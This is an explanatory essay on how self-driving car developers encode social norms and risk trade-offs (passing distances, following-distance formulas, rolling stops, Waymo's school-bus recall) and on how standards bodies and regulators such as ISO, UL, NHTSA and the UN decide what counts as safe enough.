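Uber's engineers programmed their test car to wait one second before braking hard. They probably thought of this as tuning, but they were also deciding how much risk to a person in the road to accept for a smoother ride. Driving software contains many such decisions, and most of them concern ordinary traffic.

When a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street, it can pass with the legal minimum gap, leave more room by putting two wheels over the centre line, or stay behind until the road widens. Many US states require a gap of at least three feet, and Germany requires 1.5 metres in towns. Each option shifts risk or delay between the cyclist, the passengers, oncoming drivers and the people queuing behind. Traffic law has no specific rule about a ball rolling into the road, but driving instructors teach learners to slow down because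 a child may be running after it. Slowing for every ball delays the car by a few seconds and nearly always turns out to be unnecessary.

Social norms are shared expectations about how people should treat one another, and the law covers only some of them. Human drivers each apply these norms by habit, but a company decides how its whole fleet will apply them, so all its cars may pass cyclists slightly too closely.

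Some of these choices come before anyone writes the driving software. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, 2018) gives the example of a manufacturer choosing between an expensive laser sensor and a cheaper one that works less well in rain. A manufacturer that picks the cheaper sensor accepts more risk on behalf of the people in the road.

### Rules, weights and imitation

Engineers can write social norms as rules and rank them by importance. Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy described such a scheme, which they called a rulebook, in 2019. Each rule has a measure of how badly a planned path would break it. In the simplest version, the software compares the possible paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if the paths tie.

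Suppose engineers rank a self-driving car's rules so that avoiding people comes first, staying on its own side of a solid line second, and making progress third. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the road beyond is empty, the car waits until the van leaves, because driving around it would break the rule about the line and waiting breaks only the lower-ranked rule about progress. If the engineers rank progress above the line, the car will pass the van, but it will also cross a solid line to overtake a slow tractor. They will probably write an exception for blocked lanes, then more for downed power lines and police officers' hand signals. A ranked list has the advantage that a regulator can read it and object to it, but somebody has to foresee each conflict between the rules.

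Another method is to weight each person's risk and have the software choose the path with the lowest total. For each person near the car, the software multiplies the probability of a collision by its likely severity and by the weight assigned to that person's risk, then adds up the results. The table uses invented figures for the serious injuries that might result from passing a cyclist on a two-lane road a million times.

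| Gap left | Injuries to cyclists | Injuries to people in cars | Total, equal weights | Total, cyclists count triple | Total, people in cars count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 9 | 1 | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| 1.5 m | 4 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| 2.0 m | 2 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 23 |

With equal weights, the software leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres. It leaves 2 metres if cyclists count triple, and 1 metre if people in cars count triple. The table omits the option of waiting behind the cyclist, which would prevent nearly all of these injuries. Software with that option also needs a weight for the passengers' time, and if that weight is high enough, the car will never wait.

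Software that gives equal weight to each person's injuries can still be unfair. In a well-known example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and its software minimises the expected injury. The car steers towards the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so penalises people for protecting themselves.

A developer can also train the software to copy human drivers instead of writing a rule or choosing a weight for every situation. Waymo's Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale tried this in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) and found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for complex situations. They added artificial examples of the car drifting out of position, along with penalties for events such as collisions. Their system therefore combined imitation with weights, and a company can add written rules to such a system.

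With imitation, the car learns its passing distance from data, and no line of code specifies it. Engineers can measure the gap the car leaves in tests, but they can't easily tell whether it reflects a cyclist's need for room or just the width of the roads where the company collected its data. Koopman and colleagues also point out that a learned system detects people by their statistical resemblance to those in its training data, where wheelchair users, for example, are rare. Imitation may therefore give the least guidance around the people who most need care.

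Somebody also has to decide whose driving an autonomous car should copy. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light goes green. A car that learned this habit there would be dangerous in a city where nobody expects it.

### The distance to the car in front

Even a norm that engineers have written as an equation can depend on a social choice. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules include not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. A car that follows them should never cause a crash, although another driver may still hit it.

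The rule about the car in front sets a minimum following distance. It assumes that the front car, travelling at speed u, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The rear car is travelling at speed v and takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

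The rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² before it starts to brake and (v + aρ)²/(2b) while braking. The front car covers u²/(2B) before it stops.

Take two cars travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The rear car responds in half a second and accelerates at 3 m/s² until then, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, the required gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

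If engineers assume that the following vehicle will brake at 6 m/s² or more, its braking distance falls from 57.8 to 38.5 metres and the gap falls to about 24 metres.

The longer gap allows gentler braking and leaves more room to stop on a wet road, but it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car were 5 metres long, a lane at this speed could carry about 1,500 cars an hour with 43-metre gaps, compared with about 2,500 with 24-metre gaps. Human drivers would also keep pulling into the longer gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. But if a car follows at 24 metres and manages only 4 m/s² of braking because the road is wet, it will hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s, or 28 mph. The proof that the rule prevents a collision is sound for either figure, so choosing between them is a social choice about how much traffic flow to give up for more caution.

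IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses such assumptions. For common situations, such as following another car or meeting one at an intersection, it lists what a developer's safety model must assume about other road users, including how hard they may brake or accelerate, how fast they may move sideways and how long they may take to respond. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour. In the example, the standard would require a developer to assume some value for the front car's hardest braking.

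IEEE 2846 does not set the values that developers assume for other road users' behaviour. A developer who assumes that the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s² needs a gap of 35 metres instead of 43. One who assumes that it could stop dead, as it might if it hit a fallen tree, needs 68 metres. The standard is still useful because it requires developers to state an assumption that might otherwise be hidden in the software, and a regulator can then ask why they chose that number. But it covers only other road users, so developers still have to choose between 4 and 6 m/s² for their own car's braking.

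### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to find out which norms the public wants concerns trolley cases, which drivers hardly ever face. In these cases, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Philosophers have discussed them since Philippa Foot's work in 1967, and most people would pull the switch. Widen, the lawyer in the discussion with Koopman, notes that the original puzzle was to explain why the same people condemn a doctor who kills one patient and uses his organs to save five others, and that it was never meant as advice for drivers.

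In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a version of the trolley case online, called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not stop in time and chose which of two groups it would kill. Each session had 13 scenarios, which varied the number of victims and their sex, age, fitness and social status. The scenarios also varied whether the victims were humans or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car swerved.

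In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues reported results from almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over all other factors, the probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. This preference was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. People from countries with weak legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

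Visitors to the site chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, educated men. They also had to choose a victim, but when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) offered people the option of treating different human lives equally, most took it. Even a perfect sample would not meet Widen's objection that ethics is not simply a matter of opinion for a poll to settle, because a majority can favour something unjust.

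Another objection is that the visitors knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car has uncertain information about what is around it and what will happen if it swerves. Widen had seen a system at Georgia Tech that could give each pedestrian a different risk weight, and he thought a car might get personal details from people's phones. Koopman doubted that this could work reliably in traffic. He said that if cars protected hospital staff, they might recognise only those wearing scrubs, and other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs too.

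Kuipers argued that a good driver avoids the dilemma by acting earlier. Learner drivers are taught to slow down in advance on a narrow street where someone could step out. A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 suggests how much this can matter. Waymo told NHTSA that day that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked SUV, that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is a good argument about reaction time, but the choice of 17 mph on that street mattered as much. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached the child.

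Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine poll, wrote that policymakers need not follow the public's preference for sparing children. But they said policymakers who reject it should be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car that must choose whom to spare kills a child.

Three members of the team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), also answered the charge that trolley cases are unrealistic. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, they compare the problem to bull bars, the metal frames that some owners fit to the front of a car. A bull bar protects the car but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. Owners who fit one don't choose a victim, but over thousands of crashes, bull bars change who gets hurt. A self-driving car that keeps slightly closer to cyclists than to trucks has the same effect.

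This reply gives convincing reasons for engineers to care how risk is distributed, but it is a weaker defence of the experiment's questions. Engineers can't infer how much room people think a car should leave a cyclist from whether they would save a child before a pensioner. A survey about passing distances, or about how long people would wait behind a cyclist, would be more useful to engineers.

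### Legal limits on crash choices

Germany forbids driverless vehicles to choose between crash victims by their personal features, as the Moral Machine asked people to do. Under rule 9 of its Ethics Commission's 2017 report, software must not distinguish between potential victims of an unavoidable crash by features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The rule also forbids offsetting one victim against another and sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk, but under it general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021 Germany put the ban on weighing lives by personal features into its law on driverless vehicles. A carmaker that followed the Moral Machine respondents' strong preference for sparing the young would therefore break German law.

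The ban is easy to defend because it doesn't affect a car that can't tell a person's age, and it removes any reason to collect such data. But it gives very little guidance on ordinary driving. Riding a bicycle is not a personal feature in this sense, so the rule allows every column of the passing-distance table. Wearing a helmet isn't obviously a personal feature either.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group appointed by the European Commission and chaired by Bonnefon noted that pedestrians and cyclists suffer disproportionate harm on the roads relative to the danger they create. It advised that cars may need to behave differently around them to give them the same protection as others. The group considered a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash acceptable if it follows from the way the car distributes risk all the time, provided that this aims at safer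 roads and greater equality between groups. Developers would therefore not need a separate program for choosing victims.

This advice favours giving extra weight to cyclists but does not specify how much, so a company could claim to follow it with a weight of 1.1 or 10. It is easier to apply to a fleet than to a single crash, because a regulator can compare how many cyclists and passengers the cars injure over a year. The objection to transferring risk concerns whether to release a car at all, but here it also applies to decisions that engineers make every week.

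### Rolling through stop signs

What drivers customarily do sometimes conflicts with the law, and a company then has to choose between the two in advance. In October 2020 Tesla gave some customers software that could roll through stop signs. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person had to supervise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold, or the car would come to a complete stop. The driver had to have switched the feature on, the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be good, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

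Tesla agreed to a recall in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, and disabled the feature on 53,822 cars. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue. The regulator pointed out that federal law covers unreasonable risks from "intentional design choices that are unsafe" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The software had not malfunctioned. Koopman and Widen use this case, among others, to argue that a definition of safety must cover legal and ethical constraints as well as failures.

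Tesla's rolling-stop feature matched common driving practice, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which reports that more than 95 per cent of human drivers roll through stop signs without stopping fully. Software trained to copy people would learn to do the same, and a car that always stops may surprise the driver behind. Tesla knew of no crash or injury linked to the feature, although only a few thousand cars had the software until late 2021.

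The case for a full stop is stronger, because the conditions for rolling through depended on what the car could detect. A pedestrian the cameras miss is safer if the car always stops, and a stopped car is easier for other people to predict. Most drivers' habits are poor evidence of what is safe, since drivers rarely learn how close they came to hitting someone. If lawmakers think rolling is harmless at quiet intersections, they can replace the stop signs there with yield signs for everybody, but a carmaker has no authority to make that change on its own.

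The conflict continued after the recall. In October 2025 NHTSA began to investigate traffic violations by Teslas using the system, including driving through red lights. The investigation covered an estimated 2.9 million cars (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)). The same month Tesla revived a driving mode called Mad Max, and drivers soon reported that cars using it rolled through stop signs and exceeded speed limits. NHTSA said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying the law (Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*). Tesla can't rely on that answer for its Robotaxi service once nobody is behind the wheel. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)). The petition offered three video links as evidence, and NHTSA will use the review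 only to decide whether to grant the petition.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule, though no one intended them to.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. After a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

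Staying put for children and making way for buses are both sensible norms, but the software gave the wrong one priority. This did no visible harm until the change in prediction brought the two into conflict. An engineer who reviewed only the new prediction code could easily have missed the mistake, because it lay in how that code interacted with an older feature.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025. By 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over making way. It knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions. But on 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that five violations had occurred since Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about eight hours on school days, around the times when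 children travel. Waymo refused, and when it announced a recall on 5 December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. The district's transport director counted two or three more violations after the test. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

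One of these incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Correcting the order of the rules could not prevent this, because Waymo had also given the remote assistant the power to send the car on. A safer design would keep the car stationary unless two assistants agreed that it could proceed, though this would add some delay behind ordinary buses.

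Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Waymo's Safety Board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but its filing doesn't give them. A fair comparison would need the number of times that Waymos and other cars met a stopped bus. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, the school district would have a good reason to be stricter with the company. The district attributes the fall from at least 10,000 violations a year to fewer repeat offenders, so tickets evidently change how some people drive. Waymo's cars share their software, so the fleet is more like one driver who has been caught two dozen times.

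In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the recall had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)). Both statements may be true, because the later incidents could have happened mostly in the winter, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed, and it has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

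### Who should choose the norms

Engineers have to set numbers in the software, such as the distance a vehicle keeps when passing a cyclist, and they often know better than anyone how those numbers affect injuries. That knowledge does not give them the authority to decide how much delay to accept for a cyclist's safety. Many of these choices also fall to whoever happens to be working on that part of the code. Engineers should at least tell managers which numbers involve such a choice.

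Companies have the authority to design their own products, but they have customers to please. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports that 76 per cent of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People nevertheless preferred to buy a car that would protect them, so a company that follows demand will tend to favour its passengers. Letting the customer choose does not solve this, because the choice also affects pedestrians who have not agreed to it. Tesla's drivers, for example, had to opt in to an "Assertive" mode before their cars would roll through stop signs at intersections that pedestrians were also using.

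The public bears the risk, so it has a strong claim to a say. An online poll is a poor way to consult people, because they answer in seconds and never see the consequences of their answers. A regulator would get much better advice from a group of residents who spent a weekend studying the passing-distance table and hearing from cyclists and bus drivers.

Legislators and regulators can decide on everyone's behalf, and voters can remove legislators and the people who appoint regulators. But their rules are incomplete, and obeying them strictly can be dangerous, as when a car can only avoid a downed power line by crossing a solid lane marking. A company should not decide privately when its cars may break such rules. The European Commission's experts suggested that governments revise the rules or work out when a car may break them.

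The law can let the company decide how smoothly a car brakes at a red light, because that matters mainly to the passengers. Where a company gains by putting more risk on people outside the car, a public body should set the limit or at least approve the one the company chooses. This would cover passing distances, speeds near schools, the order of priority around emergency vehicles and the braking assumed when calculating the following distance.

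As a practical first step, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes requiring manufacturers to identify the situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road conditions or the safety of people outside the car, and to demonstrate what their cars do in each. Manufacturers would also have to define what remote assistants may authorise and publish a plain-language account for road users. NHTSA could include these requirements in its first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which it is already drafting. A demonstration with a school bus after each major release might well have caught the flaw that appeared in Waymo's software in August 2025, although the requirements would not have exposed every flaw.

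The people who see a problem first also need the authority to act on it. Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses and knew within days when a Waymo passed one. It could issue tickets, but Texas law prevents local governments from regulating automated vehicles, so it could only ask Waymo to pause during school bus hours. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to, but did not order it to. A state could let a school district suspend driverless cars near its bus routes for a few weeks after repeated violations. This would inconvenience some passengers, but the decision would be made by people who answer to the children's parents.

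## How standards bodies settle what is safe enough

Industry standards for automated vehicles describe in great detail how to develop a car and document its safety, but they mostly leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer. An engineer who has to choose how hard a robotaxi will brake, for example, may not find the number in a standard. Governments have only recently begun to limit how much risk developers can choose to accept.

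### From proposal to published standard

A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee of interested parties has agreed on under a standards body's rules. Suppose some engineers want a standard for what a driverless car must do after it hits somebody, so that no other car drags a pedestrian as Cruise's did. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one per country, and one of them can propose the project to the relevant committee. At least two-thirds of the committee members who vote must support it, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to send experts.

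Those experts write a draft. The committee's members comment on it, often line by line, and the experts have to respond. ISO then gives all its national members 12 weeks to vote on the revised text. The text passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it still needs technical changes, the members vote again on a final draft. All this usually takes about three years. ISO then reviews the standard at least every five years and decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

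The limit on opposing votes lets a minority block a draft that most countries support. If 17 of the committee's countries vote and 5 object, 71 per cent are in favour but 29 per cent are against, so the draft fails. It passes if one of the five switches its vote. A committee that can't agree on a number therefore has a strong incentive to let each developer choose and justify its own.

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, so it doesn't require unanimity. At IEEE, individual experts usually vote, rather than countries. Three-quarters of the balloting group must return a ballot, and three-quarters of those who vote for or against must approve. At UL, an American safety organisation, a majority of a technical panel must take part in the vote, and two-thirds of the votes must be in favour. The American National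 Standards Institute accredits IEEE and UL and requires them to consider objections, allow appeals and prevent any one interest from dominating. Its customary test for safety standards is that no single group, such as manufacturers, should hold more than a third of the seats.

Employers generally pay for the experts' time and travel, while the standards bodies get their income from membership fees and sales of the documents. Unlike a carmaker, a cyclists' association usually can't afford to send someone to several meetings a year.

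### Why decide together

A company learns mostly from its own mistakes, but a standards committee can turn one company's accident into a check that other companies perform too. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, contains long lists of unusual conditions for developers to consider. An engineer who has never thought about downed power lines or a stadium crowd that overloads the phone network can find such conditions there before a car encounters them on the road.

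A common standard can also protect careful companies from careless rivals. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend $30 million on extra tests (all figures here are invented). A company that skips the tests launches first and takes $50 million of business from a rival that runs them, but each untested launch costs both companies an expected $40 million in lost public trust. If both test, each loses $30 million. If only one skips the tests, it gains $10 million and its rival loses $120 million. If both skip them, each loses $80 million. Each company does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both tested. A mandatory standard solves this problem, but a voluntary one may not, because each company still gains by ignoring it.

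Standards can also relieve individuals of deciding alone how much risk is acceptable, which nobody should have to do. If a fair and competent body has set a limit, an engineer can work to it and cite it when a manager wants to exceed it. This only works if the committee sets the limit itself, whereas ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts instead.

### What the main standards require

The documents differ in subject and in how binding their language is. An ISO committee can publish a technical specification (TS) or publicly available specification (PAS) without a vote of ISO's whole membership, and usually does so because the subject is still developing.

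| Document | What the developer should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Rate the hazards that malfunctions could cause and add matching safeguards | Dangers from a system that works as designed |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Search for situations where limited sensors or incomplete requirements create danger | Which benchmark for acceptable risk to use |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Write a safety case for the whole system and obtain an independent assessment | What "safe" means |
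| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, check and test an automated driving system in a structured way | How much risk to accept at release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Manage training data and argue that the AI components are safe | How many errors to tolerate |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Find out what affected people value and turn it into design requirements | Which values should prevail |
| BS 8611 (2023) | Look for ethical hazards of robots, such as deception and over-reliance | How to weigh them against benefits |
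| ISO 39003 (2023) | Consider ethics when designing how a car makes decisions | Which outcomes to prefer |

The technical standards fit together by covering different parts of a problem, such as a car failing to see a road worker in yellow clothing. If a broken camera cable caused the failure, ISO 26262 applies. If the camera works but the software still misses the worker, ISO 21448 applies, and it treats the clothing as a condition that triggers a weakness in the design. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer would check whether the training data contained enough people dressed like that. ISO/TS 5083 covers how to test the complete driving system, and under UL 4600 the developer has to explain in the safety case why the remaining danger is acceptable.

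A developer following IEEE 7000, an ethics standard, would consult road workers early and might learn that they fear cars that creep forward more than cars that stop too often. It would then write a requirement about creeping and trace it through the design. But the developer ranks the values, so it could record the workers' concern, put passengers' time first, and still follow the process correctly. BS 8611 and ISO 39003, which also cover ethics, contain only guidance.

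Koopman and Widen find gaps in the technical standards. ISO 21448 allows for incomplete requirements but assumes that developers can make them complete enough before release. Traditional safety cases cover a system only in a stated environment and often rely on a human operator to keep it there, as when a pilot avoids a storm. In an autonomous car, the software has to do this. UL 4600 defines harm the most broadly of the three standards they compare, since it includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury.

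### Two companies, one standard

Under UL 4600, a system is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable by the safety case's definition. A risk is acceptable if it is low enough for the system to meet the overall risk level set in the safety case. The developer writes the safety case and therefore, as Koopman and Widen point out, decides what "safe" means.

Suppose one company sets its target at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US average, and another sets its target at 0.3. Both conform to the standard if they write thorough safety cases, collect good evidence and satisfy an independent assessor. If each fleet drives 500 million miles a year and just meets its target, the first will kill an average of 6 people a year and the second 1.5. An assessor might well object to a target of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, but the standard sets no limit above which the assessor must refuse.

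Developers also have to decide whether to add up the risks from separate hazards. Engineers who use ISO 26262 normally reduce the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level and call the system safe once they have dealt with them all. Koopman and Widen note that the standard does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. Suppose a car has 200 separate hazards, each of which will kill one person in 10 billion miles. Each looks negligible, but together they cause two deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human average. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding the risks, which would reveal this rate, but the developer would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

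Standards committees can reasonably defend leaving out a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A slow shuttle in a retirement village and a truck on a motorway need different limits, and a committee made up largely of industry engineers has no mandate to set either. But unless a body with a mandate sets the limit, the company will set its own.

### How the law gives standards force

A standard is voluntary until a law, contract or court gives it force. In Europe, manufacturers need approval before they can sell a new type of vehicle. They give an authority documents and vehicles to test, and the authority checks them against detailed rules. Many of those rules come from the United Nations. EU law incorporates them either as requirements for approval or as alternatives to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025).

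After an accident, a company that followed a recognised standard can offer this as evidence that it took reasonable care, and an injured person can use a departure from the standard as evidence that it didn't. Neither usually settles the case. Following the standard may not be enough because a whole industry can be careless, and in 1932 an American appeals court held that a tugboat company should have had working radios even though few of its competitors did.

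In the US, NHTSA sets federal safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if a vehicle appears not to. Self-certification is quick, and it makes the manufacturer clearly responsible for its declaration. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the agency designed its standards primarily around cars with human drivers, and none of them tests how well software drives. No federal rule requires a robotaxi company to follow ISO 26262 or UL 4600 either.

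NHTSA can't simply adopt those documents as federal standards. According to NHTSA's *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* (2026), the law requires federal standards to be objective and practicable, with test procedures that others can repeat. A braking distance easily meets that requirement, but a safety case is much harder to fit in because two competent assessors can disagree about the same argument.

### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's Cybercab

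Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have both built robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox certified in July 2022 that its vehicle complied with the federal standards, and NHTSA began to investigate the following March (Gear Live, 2026). Zoox later told the agency that it had certified the vehicle in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but would request an exemption because the agency read them differently. In August 2025 NHTSA closed the investigation and let Zoox demonstrate the vehicles on public roads, on the condition that the company remove or cover every statement that they complied with the standards.

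To charge for rides, Zoox needed a further exemption, which NHTSA (2026) granted from 31 July. It lasts two years and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. The agency had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA can change the operating conditions as the technology develops. According to CarScoops (2026), which cites Reuters, Zoox must also file extra reports, keep its remote operators in the US and publish a map of where its vehicles run. The government can withdraw the exemption if it finds a serious safety problem.

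Tesla certified the Cybercab itself instead of asking for an exemption, and began commercial rides in Austin with a few of the cars on 3 September. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car with no driver (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A week later, it sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath.

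Part of the investigation into Tesla's Cybercab concerns a braking standard that states, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The Cybercab has no obvious foot control. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but its public filing contains only one sentence, which reads, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rivers (2026) allows in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla may have a creative answer. The investigation is not a finding that the car breaks the law.

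The existing standards remain in force until NHTSA replaces them, and Tesla has no authority to repeal a braking rule, just as it had none to let its cars roll through stop signs. Tesla's defenders can argue that a brake pedal protects nobody in a car without a driver, and NHTSA largely agrees. In June it proposed changing the braking standard for such cars, and it is working on similar changes for wipers, lights and mirrors. Axios observes in *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) that Tesla and the government share a goal and may differ mainly over timing.

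The exemption process also informs the public, because NHTSA must publish the application and invite comments. Zoox's public file includes its emergency response guide and its training material for first responders. A fire chief in Austin can find only one public sentence on the basis for Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. If Tesla is not penalized, other companies may conclude that Zoox wasted four years.

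Neither route tests whether the software drives safely. In the Zoox decision, NHTSA wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, and that it had no authority to demand better performance when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives stopping distance as an example of what the agency can compare with a car that has a brake pedal. Cathy Chase, who heads a road safety group, told Axios there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe. Her claim is too strong for Waymo, whose injury record is good, but much fairer to Zoox, which had not published enough mileage for the IIHS to calculate a crash rate.

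The US regulates a robotaxi's brakes in more detail than its driving, and will do so until NHTSA finishes the first federal performance requirements for driving software. NHTSA began work on them in March 2026 and is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather the data it needs (described in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

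### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum of governments adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, show that its simulators and other test methods are credible, monitor its vehicles after release and equip them to record safety data. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the driving system must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

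The forum adopted the rules in two forms because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries including the US and China. The US voted for it, but its vote only obliges it to consider adopting the rules into its own law. UN News expected the new framework to take effect in about a month, while Britain's transport department expected Regulation No. 185 to start in early 2027. The later date fits the treaty procedure for that regulation, which gives governments six months to object.

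The rules took about ten years to write and set no single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said they depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. They resemble UL 4600 in this respect, but under these rules an approval authority can reject the manufacturer's argument. How strict the rules are will therefore depend on the authority. A manufacturer might seek approval from a lenient one, since other countries have to recognise that approval.

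American carmakers want the US version to work differently. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked NHTSA to keep self-certification, make the requirements clear and objective, and align them with consensus standards. Consumer Reports (2026) put more emphasis on the data and reporting that regulators need for credible oversight. An objective test is fairer to companies and easier to enforce, but it covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Software that passes may still fail in a situation that wasn't tested, so a regulator that does without a safety case will need the reports even more.

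The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules on automated driving systems but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

### Britain's draft principles

In June 2026 the British government published ten draft principles for judging whether a vehicle is as safe as a careful and competent human driver, as the law requires. Under these principles, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, cooperate with the emergency services and stay within the conditions their designers intended. Under the sixth, they should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is close to Koopman's condition on risk transfer, and "disproportionate" will be as hard to define as his "substantive".

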